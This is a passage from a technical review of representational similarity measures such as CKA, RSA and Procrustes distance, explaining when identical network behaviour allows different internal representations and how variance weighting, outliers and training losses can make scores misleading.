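where Σxx holds the covariances among the inputs and Σyx those between targets and inputs. The condition involves only the product W₂W₁, which leaves many ways to divide the work between the two layers.

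Braun and colleagues assume a squared-error loss and a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output. They assume nothing about the data or the training procedure, so their description also covers solutions that ordinary training might never reach.

The first layer has to pass on the input directions that the targets depend on. It may also pass on other directions that vary in the data, as long as the readout can cancel them. In network A, the output depends only on the sum of the two inputs, but the hidden layer also carries their difference, which the readout cancels.

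Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution by what else each type minimises. In the table, H is the matrix of hidden activations for all the training inputs, and the last column refers to the matrix of dot products between the hidden representations of each pair of inputs.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Do the training data fix the pairwise similarities? |
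|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall input–output map | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes, and they reflect the structure of the targets |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes, and they reflect both inputs and targets |

General and least-squares solutions allow almost any hidden representation, which Braun and colleagues call *task-agnostic*. In both minimum-norm types, the hidden representation can vary only by rotation and reflection, which do not change dot products. The training data therefore determine every pairwise similarity, which makes these representations *task-specific*.

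Networks A and B are both least-squares solutions. A third network, C, is a minimum representation-norm solution for the same task. One of its neurons has incoming weights (0.71, 0.71) and a readout weight of 1.41, and the other neuron's weights are all zero. C gives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same activation because they require the same output. Its CKA is 0.71 with A and 0.50 with B, although all three networks compute the same function.

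Braun and colleagues illustrated the contrast with 16 items, such as a pea. Each item's target listed its position in a hierarchy of categories. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy had similar representations. In a general solution that performed the task equally well, they arranged the items' representations in the shape of an elephant.

Even a task-specific representation does not determine behaviour. For both minimum-norm types, the pairwise similarities depend on the targets only through the dot products between them. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data does not change those dot products. A network trained on the swapped labels would have the same pairwise similarities as the original, but its answers for cats and dogs would be swapped.

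### Comparing solutions by regression and RSA

Braun and colleagues then simulated how linear predictivity and RSA behave as networks move among their optimal solutions. They used a random regression task with 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons, 2 outputs and 4 training examples. They changed the weights at random over 100 steps while keeping each network at an optimal solution of the same type. They compared networks that computed the same function and networks that computed different ones.

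Linear predictivity depended mainly on the type of solution. On average, it was only slightly higher between networks with the same function than between networks with different functions. For networks with different functions, scores were highest when predicting from a least-squares solution and lowest when predicting from a minimum weight-norm solution. For networks with the same function, scores were lowest when predicting a task-agnostic representation from a task-specific one.

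These results follow from the number of dimensions. A task-agnostic representation also carries irrelevant input directions, which a regression can use to fit other representations, while a task-specific one lacks the directions needed for the reverse regression. The small task exaggerates the effect, because a regression from any representation that keeps four examples linearly independent can fit every other representation of those four. Braun and colleagues present the simulations as illustrations and note that exact outcomes depend on the task and settings.

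The RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably whenever one of the two solutions was task-agnostic, whether or not the two solutions computed the same function. For pairs of task-specific solutions the correlation stayed constant, but it was below 1 when the solutions were of different minimum-norm types, even if they computed the same function. RSA can therefore indicate a shared function in these networks only if the researcher knows each network's solution type.

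Braun and colleagues also fitted a linear decoder to the hidden layer at the start. It soon failed as the weights changed, even though the network's output stayed stable. They relate this finding to the drift of neural activity in animal brains.

### Function-preserving changes in nonlinear networks

A complete description of all optimal solutions is not available for nonlinear networks, even those with two layers. But researchers know many changes that alter a nonlinear network's hidden layer and leave its output alone. Braun and colleagues used several that work for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

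- **Permutation** reorders the neurons in a layer together with their outgoing weights.
- **Rescaling** multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number α and its outgoing weights by 1/α.
- **Nuisance neurons** have arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
- **Duplication** copies a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy.
- **Input-nullspace changes** alter first-layer weights along directions that never occur in the data, such as pixels that are always blank. They preserve the output only for inputs that also lack those directions.

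Permutation does not affect CKA or Procrustes distance, but other changes on the list can. Replacing network A's first neuron with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weight, would give a network whose CKA with the original A is 0.71, about the same as B's.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, reduce a broad class of function-preserving changes in a network to adding, duplicating and scaling its features. This lets them write a representation's geometry as the sum of an essential part and an auxiliary part. They find that the geometry can vary somewhat without changing the function even in networks without surplus parameters, and that it can vary more as parameters are added.

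To show how much a trained network's internal representation can vary, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Training from small initial weights gave it a task-specific representation. They then changed its activations for 1,024 training images until the activations, drawn as a picture, showed two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every image in the training set.

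That requirement is weaker than preserving the function, because it allowed the network's confidence to change and did not cover new images. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried the changes that preserve the function exactly, and these were enough to make the pairwise similarities task-agnostic. The experiments show that a network with given behaviour can have such representations, but not that training would produce them by itself.

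### Why weight noise restricts the hidden layer

Trained networks often have representations that reflect their task, so Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that would favour these representations. Good performance on new data doesn't favour them, because A, B and C give the same output for every input and so have the same error on any test set. More generally, the test error of a two-layer linear network depends only on the product W₂W₁, and many different hidden layers can give the same product.

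Robustness to noise in the inputs does not favour task-specific representations either. If independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² disturbs every input, the expected loss rises by

(σ²/2) · ‖W₂W₁‖²

which again involves only the product. Least-squares solutions minimise this quantity, and their hidden layers can still be almost arbitrary.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. If Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ are the disturbances to the two weight matrices, the output becomes

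(W₂ + Ξ₂)(W₁ + Ξ₁)x = W₂W₁x + Ξ₂h + W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂Ξ₁x

Large activations amplify noise in the readout (the term Ξ₂h), and large readout weights amplify noise in the first layer (W₂Ξ₁x). The last term does not depend on the network's weights. If the noise is independent with mean zero, and its variances are scaled to suit the sizes of the inputs and outputs, the expected loss depends on the solution only through ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², which minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. Different noise variances would only change the relative weight of ‖H‖² and ‖W₂‖².

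| Network | ‖W₂W₁‖² (input noise) | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² (weight noise) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 300 |
| C | 2 | 4 |

Input noise affects the three networks equally. Weight noise hurts B by far the most, because B multiplies noise in one readout weight by activations of 10 and noise in one neuron's incoming weights by a readout weight of 10. A does worse than C because A's hidden layer, unlike C's, also represents the irrelevant difference between the inputs. That activity increases ‖H‖² without improving the output.

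The proofs cover only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on MNIST from eight random starts. Rescaling, nuisance neurons and duplication all made test error rise faster under weight noise. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Under input noise, only the input-nullspace changes were harmful. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased test error.

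Braun and colleagues suggest that shared representations may arise because training favours robustness to weight noise, for instance through penalties on large weights. If so, similar representations in two networks may reflect how the networks were trained as well as what they compute.

### What representations guarantee about readouts

The example of the two readouts is consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's theorem that similar representations are functionally similar. The theorem assumes ideal readouts, so it guarantees only that the two networks could behave alike after their readouts are refitted. They could, because A's hidden layer supports the readouts (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally well.

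Almudévar and Ortega also prove that functional similarity carries over from finer tasks to coarser ones. If two representations contain the same information about which of 100 kinds of object an image shows, they also contain the same information about which of 20 broader groups the object belongs to. For readouts of limited power, the proof requires that a permitted readout is still permitted after its answers are coarsened.

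One study tested the link from representation to behaviour on 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. It measured representational similarity as the share of variance in one layer that a map from the other could reconstruct, taking the lower score of the two directions. It measured behavioural similarity by stitching. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept their accuracy.

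A score very near 1 thus reliably indicated that one layer could replace the other through a trained connection, but a low score did not rule this out. Almudévar and Ortega tested only supervised image models, and they compared convolutional networks only with each other and fully connected networks only with each other. They did not test transformers.

Scores below 1 have a more exact interpretation for linear readouts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start from a target z that assigns a number to each comparison input. They find the best readout weights w for the representation X and v for Y, subject to a penalty, and average the agreement of the two decoded signals over many targets. If the penalty is on the size of the weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA:

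CKA(X, Y) = E⟨Xw, Yv⟩ / √( E‖Xw‖² · E‖Yv‖² )

where E is the average over targets. If the penalty is on the size of the decoded signal instead, the same calculation gives mean squared CCA for representations of equal width.

This explains why CKA and CCA disagree about networks A and B. To decode the second input from B, a readout needs a large weight on B's weak neuron. A penalty on weights limits that weight, so the decoded signal is faint and CKA is low. Without such a penalty, both inputs are equally easy to decode from either network, and CCA is 1. Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore partly means judging whether large readout weights are a disadvantage, as they are under weight noise.

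The equality depends on which tasks are averaged. Harvey and colleagues assume that the target values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as if each photograph received its own random number. In most real tasks, similar photographs tend to have the same answer. CKA therefore averages over many unrealistic tasks, and two networks can agree more or less on a particular task than we would expect from their score.

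Harvey and colleagues prove a bound for Procrustes distance rather than an equality. If the distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, the average difference between their decoded signals must also be small. But when the pairwise similarities differ along many dimensions, the Procrustes distance can be large even though the decoded signals differ little on average. Procrustes is therefore the stricter measure. Even when the average difference is small, the difference on one task can be large. With n comparison inputs, the squared difference on a single task can be up to n times the average. The results apply to linear regression, and Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers to future work.

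### Whether similar outputs imply similar representations

Networks A, B and C show that equal outputs do not generally imply similar hidden layers. For the last hidden layer of many practical models, a stronger link exists. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute the probability of an answer y to an input x as

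p(y|x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) )

where f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the answer. This family includes standard classifiers and language models such as GPT-2, for which the answers are possible next tokens (words or parts of words).

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map connects their representations. The theorem requires the vectors f(x) and g(y), measured from a reference input and answer, to span the whole representation space, so there must be more possible answers than dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and at most thousands of dimensions. The task of networks A and C has only one output, too few to determine two hidden dimensions, which is why no invertible map connects them. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees a perfect score only for measures such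 as mean CCA. CKA can still be low, as it is for A and B.

The guarantee does not hold when the probabilities are only almost equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations. In their construction, every answer vector has the same length ρ, and each input's representation is closest in direction to the vector for its top-ranked answer. A second model rearranges the answer vectors and moves the inputs with them, so each input keeps its top-ranked answer but its runner-up may change.

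As ρ grows, the input representations do not change, but both models assign nearly all the probability to the top answer, so changing which answer ranks second hardly affects the KL divergence. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both get arbitrarily close to zero training loss without having similar representations.

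Nielsen and colleagues found a related effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in a retrained copy they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55. However, their outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Both networks also had only two dimensions in which to arrange the ten classes, so the example shows that such rearrangements occur in training but not how common they are in models of ordinary width.

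Two networks must have similar representations if their outputs are close enough under a stricter measure. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on standardised log probabilities, in which unlikely answers count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For the two CIFAR-10 networks, that limit is 0.25, but their actual distance was about 1.55. For a layer of 768 neurons, the width of BERT base, the limit is about 0.00065.

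The distance may be useful even where the bound is not. In experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations and outputs that were closer by this distance.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a related bound for the same kind of model, using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

representational dissimilarity ≤ C · (logit distance) / σ_min

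Here σ_min is the smallest singular value of a matrix built from the answer vectors, and C is a constant. If the readout barely depends on some direction of the representation, σ_min is close to zero and the bound allows large differences between representations. Similar logits therefore constrain a representation only in the directions that the readout uses.

### Hard tasks and minimal networks

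These guarantees stop at the last hidden layer. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that for hard tasks the constraint extends to much earlier layers. Their reasoning is that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two are more likely to resemble each other. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by the smallest number of neurons in that layer whose nonlinearity a network must use to solve it.

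Yamins and Nayebi's theory connects two kinds of alignment between networks. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's layer into the other's. In strong alignment, individual neurons match one to one, apart from rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment of the neurons in use at the earlier one. A ReLU's response has a kink where its input crosses zero, and such a map cannot remove the kink or move it to other inputs. If the layers match both before and after the nonlinearity, the kinks must coincide, so the neurons that cause them must match too. Linear networks have no kinks, which is why the representations of even minimal ones can still be rotated.

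Under a further theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call *zippering*, two networks that match weakly at their final layer must align strongly at their earlier layers, provided every earlier layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron is redundant. This holds for all possible weights except a set of measure zero. They conclude that similar representations are probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

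This is compatible with the elephants, because nuisance neurons and duplicates are redundant by definition and the theorem doesn't cover networks that contain them. Its practical relevance depends on whether trained networks are close enough to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that many may be, since larger models keep improving and so presumably use their extra capacity. That evidence is indirect, and they recommend measuring how close networks are to minimal by pruning them or retraining them with narrower layers. They also acknowledge that training does not choose weights uniformly and might favour the exceptional cases, though they see no reason to expect this.

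Requiring a match at the final layer is also demanding. Nielsen and colleagues' construction shows that near-equal probabilities do not ensure one. Yamins and Nayebi allow a small mismatch, but it can grow by a constant factor at each layer going back from the final layer, and their bound uses the squared mismatch. If the factor were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared mismatch by about a million. They have not calculated the factors for real architectures. For transformers, they find that strong alignment applies inside the attention and feedforward parts of each block but not to the residual stream, the running sum that connects the blocks and that researchers often compare.

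Two networks can align strongly without scoring high on CKA or RSA. For example, they can have the same set of neurons but different numbers of copies of each, which changes the pairwise similarities. Yamins and Nayebi build on the work of Theiss and colleagues to separate a core set of similarities, which does align, from a part that is irrelevant to the task and can dominate the raw score. They describe ways to remove the irrelevant part before comparing networks.

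Their theory also implies that, among networks that perform a hard task well, regression should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA, because it can compensate for duplicated and rescaled neurons. Bo and colleagues found the opposite in their vision models, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the many untrained and weak networks in that collection. But the ReSi benchmark's output test compared only trained networks, and linear regression still did worse than linear CKA in all three worked examples. These results count against the prediction unless the networks were far from minimal or their tasks were too easy, neither of which ReSi measured.

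## Which differences a similarity score registers and which it ignores

The activations in a layer usually vary a lot along a few directions and very little along the rest. Each similarity measure weights differences along these directions by its own rule. None of these rules depends on how the readout uses a direction, so a measure can give almost no weight to the one direction that determines the behaviour.

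### Weighting by variance

Suppose a layer has three neurons and its centred activation matrix X has singular values 10, 1 and 1. The square of each singular value is the total variance along one principal component, so the first component accounts for 100 of the 102 units of variance. If we delete the two small components, the resulting matrix Y still has three columns but varies along only one direction.

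The deleted components are uncorrelated with the remaining one, so YᵀX equals YᵀY. The norms in the formula for CKA are then

‖YᵀX‖² = 100², ‖XᵀX‖ = √(100² + 1² + 1²) = √10002, ‖YᵀY‖ = 100

CKA = 100² / (√10002 · 100) = 100/√10002 ≈ 0.9999

The CKA distance, 1 − CKA, is about 0.0001. The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both matrices to norm 1, is 2 − 2 · (10/√102), or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. Mean CCA averages one perfect correlation and two zeros, so its distance is about 0.67. The PWCCA distance is about 0.2 if each neuron carries one component.

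Now suppose that the correct label for each input is the sign of its second component, and that the first and third components are unrelated to the label. A linear probe on X can classify every input correctly, but any probe on Y performs at chance, even though the CKA between X and Y is 0.9999. If the label depended on the first component instead, the deletion would not affect accuracy, and the mean-CCA distance of 0.67 would be misleading.

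The same calculation works for any singular values σᵢ and any choice of components to keep:

CKA = √( Σ σᵢ⁴ over kept components / Σ σᵢ⁴ over all components )

squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2√( Σ σᵢ² over kept components / Σ σᵢ² over all components )

mean CCA = number of kept components / number of all components

Doubling a component's singular value multiplies its weight by 16 in CKA and by 4 in Procrustes distance, but leaves its weight in mean CCA unchanged. These different weightings matter most when a representation has many small components. If one component has a singular value of 10 and a hundred others have a singular value of 1, the hundred small ones together account for half the variance. If all hundred are deleted, the CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.995, while the squared Procrustes distance rises to 0.59.

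### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues deleted components from the last layer of a pretrained BERT base model, starting with the smallest, and measured the accuracy of a linear probe on the SST-2 film reviews. They called a deletion detectable once the distance it caused exceeded the average distance between copies of BERT trained from different seeds.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
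|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletion, and chance is 50 per cent. By the time the CKA distance exceeded the baseline, only about 23 of the 768 components were left and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. The measures are in the same order as in the three-neuron example, and this order fits their ranking on the benchmark task with deleted components.

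These thresholds depend on each measure's baseline, which is the distance it gives between seeds. A measure with a larger baseline needs a larger change to exceed it. This should have put PWCCA at a disadvantage, but it still reached its threshold first. A measure might reasonably give small components little weight, since deleting more than half of them lowered the probe's accuracy by only five percentage points. But CKA continues to discount them even when their combined loss has become serious.

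### Moving some of the points

A score can also be low for two representations that support the same behaviour. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how far CKA falls under one simple change. They take a representation X, leave a share ρ of its points where they are (the set S), and move all the others a distance c in a single direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the shifted copy approaches

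ρ/(1 − ρ) · ( ‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖² ) · √PR, with PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i. The participation ratio (PR) estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and equals the number of neurons if the variance is the same in every direction.

The limit does not depend on the direction of the shift. After a very large shift, the similarity between two inputs in the shifted copy depends almost entirely on whether each of them moved. CKA then measures how strongly the original representation separated the moved points from the others. It would stay close to 1 if X consisted of two tight clusters of equal size and one of them moved, but would fall close to 0 if the moved and unmoved points overlapped heavily in X.

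The formula also covers the extreme case of a single outlier, because centring makes moving every point but one equivalent to moving that one point in the opposite direction. With 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0001. If the outlier had a typical squared length before it moved and the participation ratio is 100, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points have kept their positions relative to one another.

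Such a shift need not affect the network's output, because the next layer computes the same values as before if its weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues also show that if a flat boundary separates the two groups, the shift can follow a direction that preserves both the boundary and the margins on either side.

The first test used artificial data, with 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube and another 10,000 from a cube next to it. When the second cube was moved away, CKA soon dropped below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this case. The second test used the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and moved one class at a time without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could label both versions with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single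 image had a similar effect, but only at much greater distances.

Davari and colleagues also altered networks directly. They took a network with an accuracy of 85.9 per cent and trained it further to keep its original outputs while matching a CKA map they had chosen. A CKA map is a grid that shows the CKA between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers use such maps to compare architectures.

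| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy with linear CKA | Accuracy with RBF-kernel CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

The RBF kernel replaces the dot product between two inputs with a nonlinear function of the distance between them. Davari and colleagues also used pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword as target CKA maps, and the resulting networks had accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. They then gave wide networks the CKA map of a narrow one, which removed a pattern that earlier researchers had treated as characteristic of wide networks. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

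In one of the altered networks, the training had pushed a set of points from a single class far away from the rest. Nobody had specified this solution, but it is the kind of shift that the formula describes. The results show that a CKA map can change almost completely while accuracy hardly changes, but not how many individual answers changed.

### Optimising data for a high score

Another way to find out what a score depends on is to maximise it and examine the result. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), Cloos, Li and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its similarity to recordings from monkey brains was close to the maximum. As the score rose, they tested whether a linear decoder could recover task variables, such as the direction of a monkey's reach, from the optimised data.

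In one experiment, monkeys viewed moving coloured dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. A decoder could identify from the neural recordings which feature was relevant on a given trial. The decoder was less accurate on data optimised to score highly on CKA, even when CKA was close to 1. The same was true of data optimised for linear regression without cross-validation, and for some versions of regression with cross-validation and a penalty on large weights.

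The optimised data acquired the principal components of the recordings in order of variance. With angular Procrustes, a rescaled version of Procrustes distance, the smaller components appeared at much lower scores than with CKA. Cloos and colleagues explain the difference by calculating what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one component k:

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ

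Angular Procrustes is based on a cosine called the normalised Bures similarity (NBS). In the three-neuron example, replacing one of the small components with noise lowers CKA to 0.9999 and NBS to 0.990. Angular Procrustes converts NBS into an angle, which magnifies small departures from 1, so its score falls further, to 0.91.

The order in which components appeared depended little on the content of the recordings. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance along each component, the components emerged at nearly the same scores. A score therefore indicates roughly how much of the variance the data have captured. Whether that variance includes the task variables depends on which components encode them.

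For this reason there is no general threshold for a good score. Cloos and colleagues measured the score at which a decoder could recover 90 per cent of the task information in the recordings. Within one dataset, that score ranged from below 0.5 for some measures to almost 1 for others. For angular Procrustes, a score above 0.5 was enough in one dataset, but in another the score had to exceed 0.8.

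Cloos and colleagues also optimised two measures at once to see which combinations of scores were possible. For the recordings they used, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Yamins and Nayebi nevertheless argue that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity if the overall scale is free to vary. The two claims are compatible because how high the CKA must be for this to hold depends on the number of components. In the example with a hundred small components, a CKA of 0.995 went with a large Procrustes distance, and only a CKA much closer to 1 would have ruled that out.

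The results of these experiments depend on the optimiser as well as the similarity measure, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. Gradient descent might find a dataset with a high CKA that contains less of the task information than other datasets with the same CKA. The main result still holds, because a single dataset with a high score and poorly encoded task variables shows that a high score does not guarantee that those variables are encoded well.

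### Similarity scores as training losses

Engineers also optimise similarity scores by adding them to a network's training loss. They usually do this in knowledge distillation, where a small student network normally learns from a large teacher's outputs but can also learn to match the teacher's hidden layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) suits this task because it can compare layers of different widths. Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation through Hidden State Matching*, used it to distil language models into students with narrower layers than their teachers', which a cosine loss would not allow.

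Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*, tested what a similarity-based loss preserves. They created 22,026 artificial teacher vectors in 1,000 dimensions, with every pair nearly at right angles. They optimised student vectors in 500 dimensions to match these and estimated how many of the student vectors were still nearly at right angles to each other. When they minimised the CKA distance, it approached 0, but the number of such vectors fell substantially. Minimising the Procrustes distance kept more of the vectors nearly at right angles.

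They also distilled a fine-tuned BERT-large model into a student with half the layers of BERT base, matching one hidden layer. CoLA tests whether sentences are grammatical, RTE whether one sentence follows from another, and MRPC whether two sentences mean the same. The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so chance is 0, and the other two scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training loss | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
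|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels and teacher's outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| The same, with CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| The same, with Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| CKA alone | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes alone | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |

A student trained only to match the hidden layer scored at or near chance on RTE and MRPC with CKA, and not much better with Procrustes. This is weak evidence about the measures, because a loss on a hidden layer does not train the readout. The first three rows give a more useful comparison: CKA adds less than one point, and Procrustes adds about two to three and a half. The advantage of Procrustes almost disappears in a larger test, where Bhattarai and colleagues distilled a language model with 13 billion parameters into one with 1.3 billion. On three sets of instructions, the scores for the student's answers under the two losses differed by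 at most 0.11 points out of 100.

If the trouble with CKA is that it weights directions by variance, a loss that weights them by their effect on the output should do better. Saadi and Wang (2025), in *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, tried this. They estimate the importance of each coordinate i of the teacher's hidden layer h as the average size of the output's gradient with respect to it:

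Gᵢ = average over inputs of |∂(output)/∂hᵢ|

Deleting up to half of the coordinates, least important first, had little or no effect on the teacher's performance in three language tasks, but deleting the most important ones quickly ruined it. Saadi and Wang therefore use a correlation-based loss to train the student to match only the most important coordinates, keeping as many as the student's layer has neurons.

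On a dataset of film reviews, they distilled a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters into one with 124 million. Training on the teacher's outputs alone gave an accuracy of 94.2 per cent. Adding CKA raised it by 0.44 percentage points, and adding their own loss raised it by 0.88. For a BERT model distilled from 110 million to 14 million parameters, the gains were 0.55 and 1.02 points. Their loss also differs from CKA in its formula, so the choice of coordinates may not account for the whole difference. CKA helped in both cases even though it ignores the output.

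Matching a teacher's hidden layers may be less useful in the initial training of large language models. *A Compute-Matched Study of Hidden Layer Distillation for LLM Pre-Training* compares methods with equal compute, using a teacher of 3.4 billion parameters and students of 123 million and 735 million. Students that also matched the teacher's hidden layers did not consistently outperform students that learned from its outputs alone.

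A loss can also raise the score on training data without having the intended effect on new data. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained networks to recognise imagined movements from electrical recordings of the brain. To give different people's representations of the same movements a similar structure, they added λ(1 − CKA) to the loss, where λ sets the term's weight. CKA rose within training batches, but when they increased λ from 0 to 30, agreement between people's representations on held-out data, measured by RSA, fell from 0.153 to 0.135, and accuracy from 0.248 to 0.236.

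Those declines are small, and the random seed accounted for more than half of the variance in the representational measures. The networks' accuracy was also not far above the chance level of 0.20. The study is therefore evidence that the CKA term didn't help, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

Training towards a similarity score can improve behaviour that the score does not measure. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used a loss based on CKA to train vision networks to match recordings from a late stage of the macaque visual system. The networks came to behave more like humans and became more robust to adversarial inputs. In this case, the directions of large variance presumably contained information that the networks could use.

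### Whether ordinary training produces such cases

Many of these failures come from constructed examples. Ordinary training does not delete BERT's smallest components or reward a network for matching a chosen CKA map. Davari and colleagues concede that some of their transformations are "not necessarily encountered in many applications". This artificiality matters less when the score is part of a training loss, because the optimiser then adjusts the network in whatever way raises the score. For networks trained without such a loss, how much it matters has to be checked case by case.

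There is some evidence that outliers matter in practice. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study of the high CKA between the later layers of large networks, the same pattern they removed from wide networks. The study found that a few dominant inputs caused the pattern, even though nobody had moved them on purpose.

Misleadingly high scores also occur without manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, yet their filters looked very different and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

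The three-neuron example depends on a feature that matters for behaviour but has little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that develop such features through standard training, using experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). A small network learned to compute two independent features of its input, an easy one that was linear and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

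If each feature lay along a single direction and the remaining variance were spread thinly over many other directions, deleting the hard feature would change CKA by only about 0.005, but the network's accuracy on that feature would fall to chance.

The imbalance also distorted comparisons between networks, so the networks with the most similar representations were not the ones with the most similar functions. By RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In a second comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features than like other networks trained on the same hard features.

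Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the order of learning, since networks tend to learn simple features first and represent them more strongly. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. A second cause is that two networks may compute the same nonlinear feature in different ways, producing representations that no linear map can convert into one another. Similar imbalances appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, and they generally persisted under different optimisers and common forms of regularisation.

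These experiments used artificial features chosen to differ greatly in difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues point to similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data, but the size of the imbalance in a particular model has to be measured. When easy and hard features contribute equally to behaviour, a similarity measure that weights features by variance will mostly reflect the easy ones.

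Davari and colleagues do not reject linear CKA, but they urge the most caution when the training procedure is unknown or inconsistent, as it often is with pretrained models from public collections. They recommend using several measures together. For example, if CKA is close to 1 but the Procrustes distance is large, the two representations share their main directions but differ in many smaller ones, and a researcher can test whether the behaviour of interest depends on those smaller directions.

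## How the choice and number of inputs shape the score

Using several similarity measures together does not help if the choice of inputs distorts all of them. Each measure compares two systems' responses to one fixed set of inputs, so its score describes the systems only on that set. Two networks that treat animals alike but vehicles differently will look the same on photographs of animals. If there are too few inputs, even unrelated networks can have a CKA close to 1.

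### Too few inputs for the width of the layer

Suppose X and Y each have n rows and p columns of independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two matrices have nothing in common, so a useful score would be about 0. The norms in the formula for linear CKA show what happens instead:

- YᵀX has p² entries. Each is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers and has an expected square of n, so ‖YᵀX‖² is about np².
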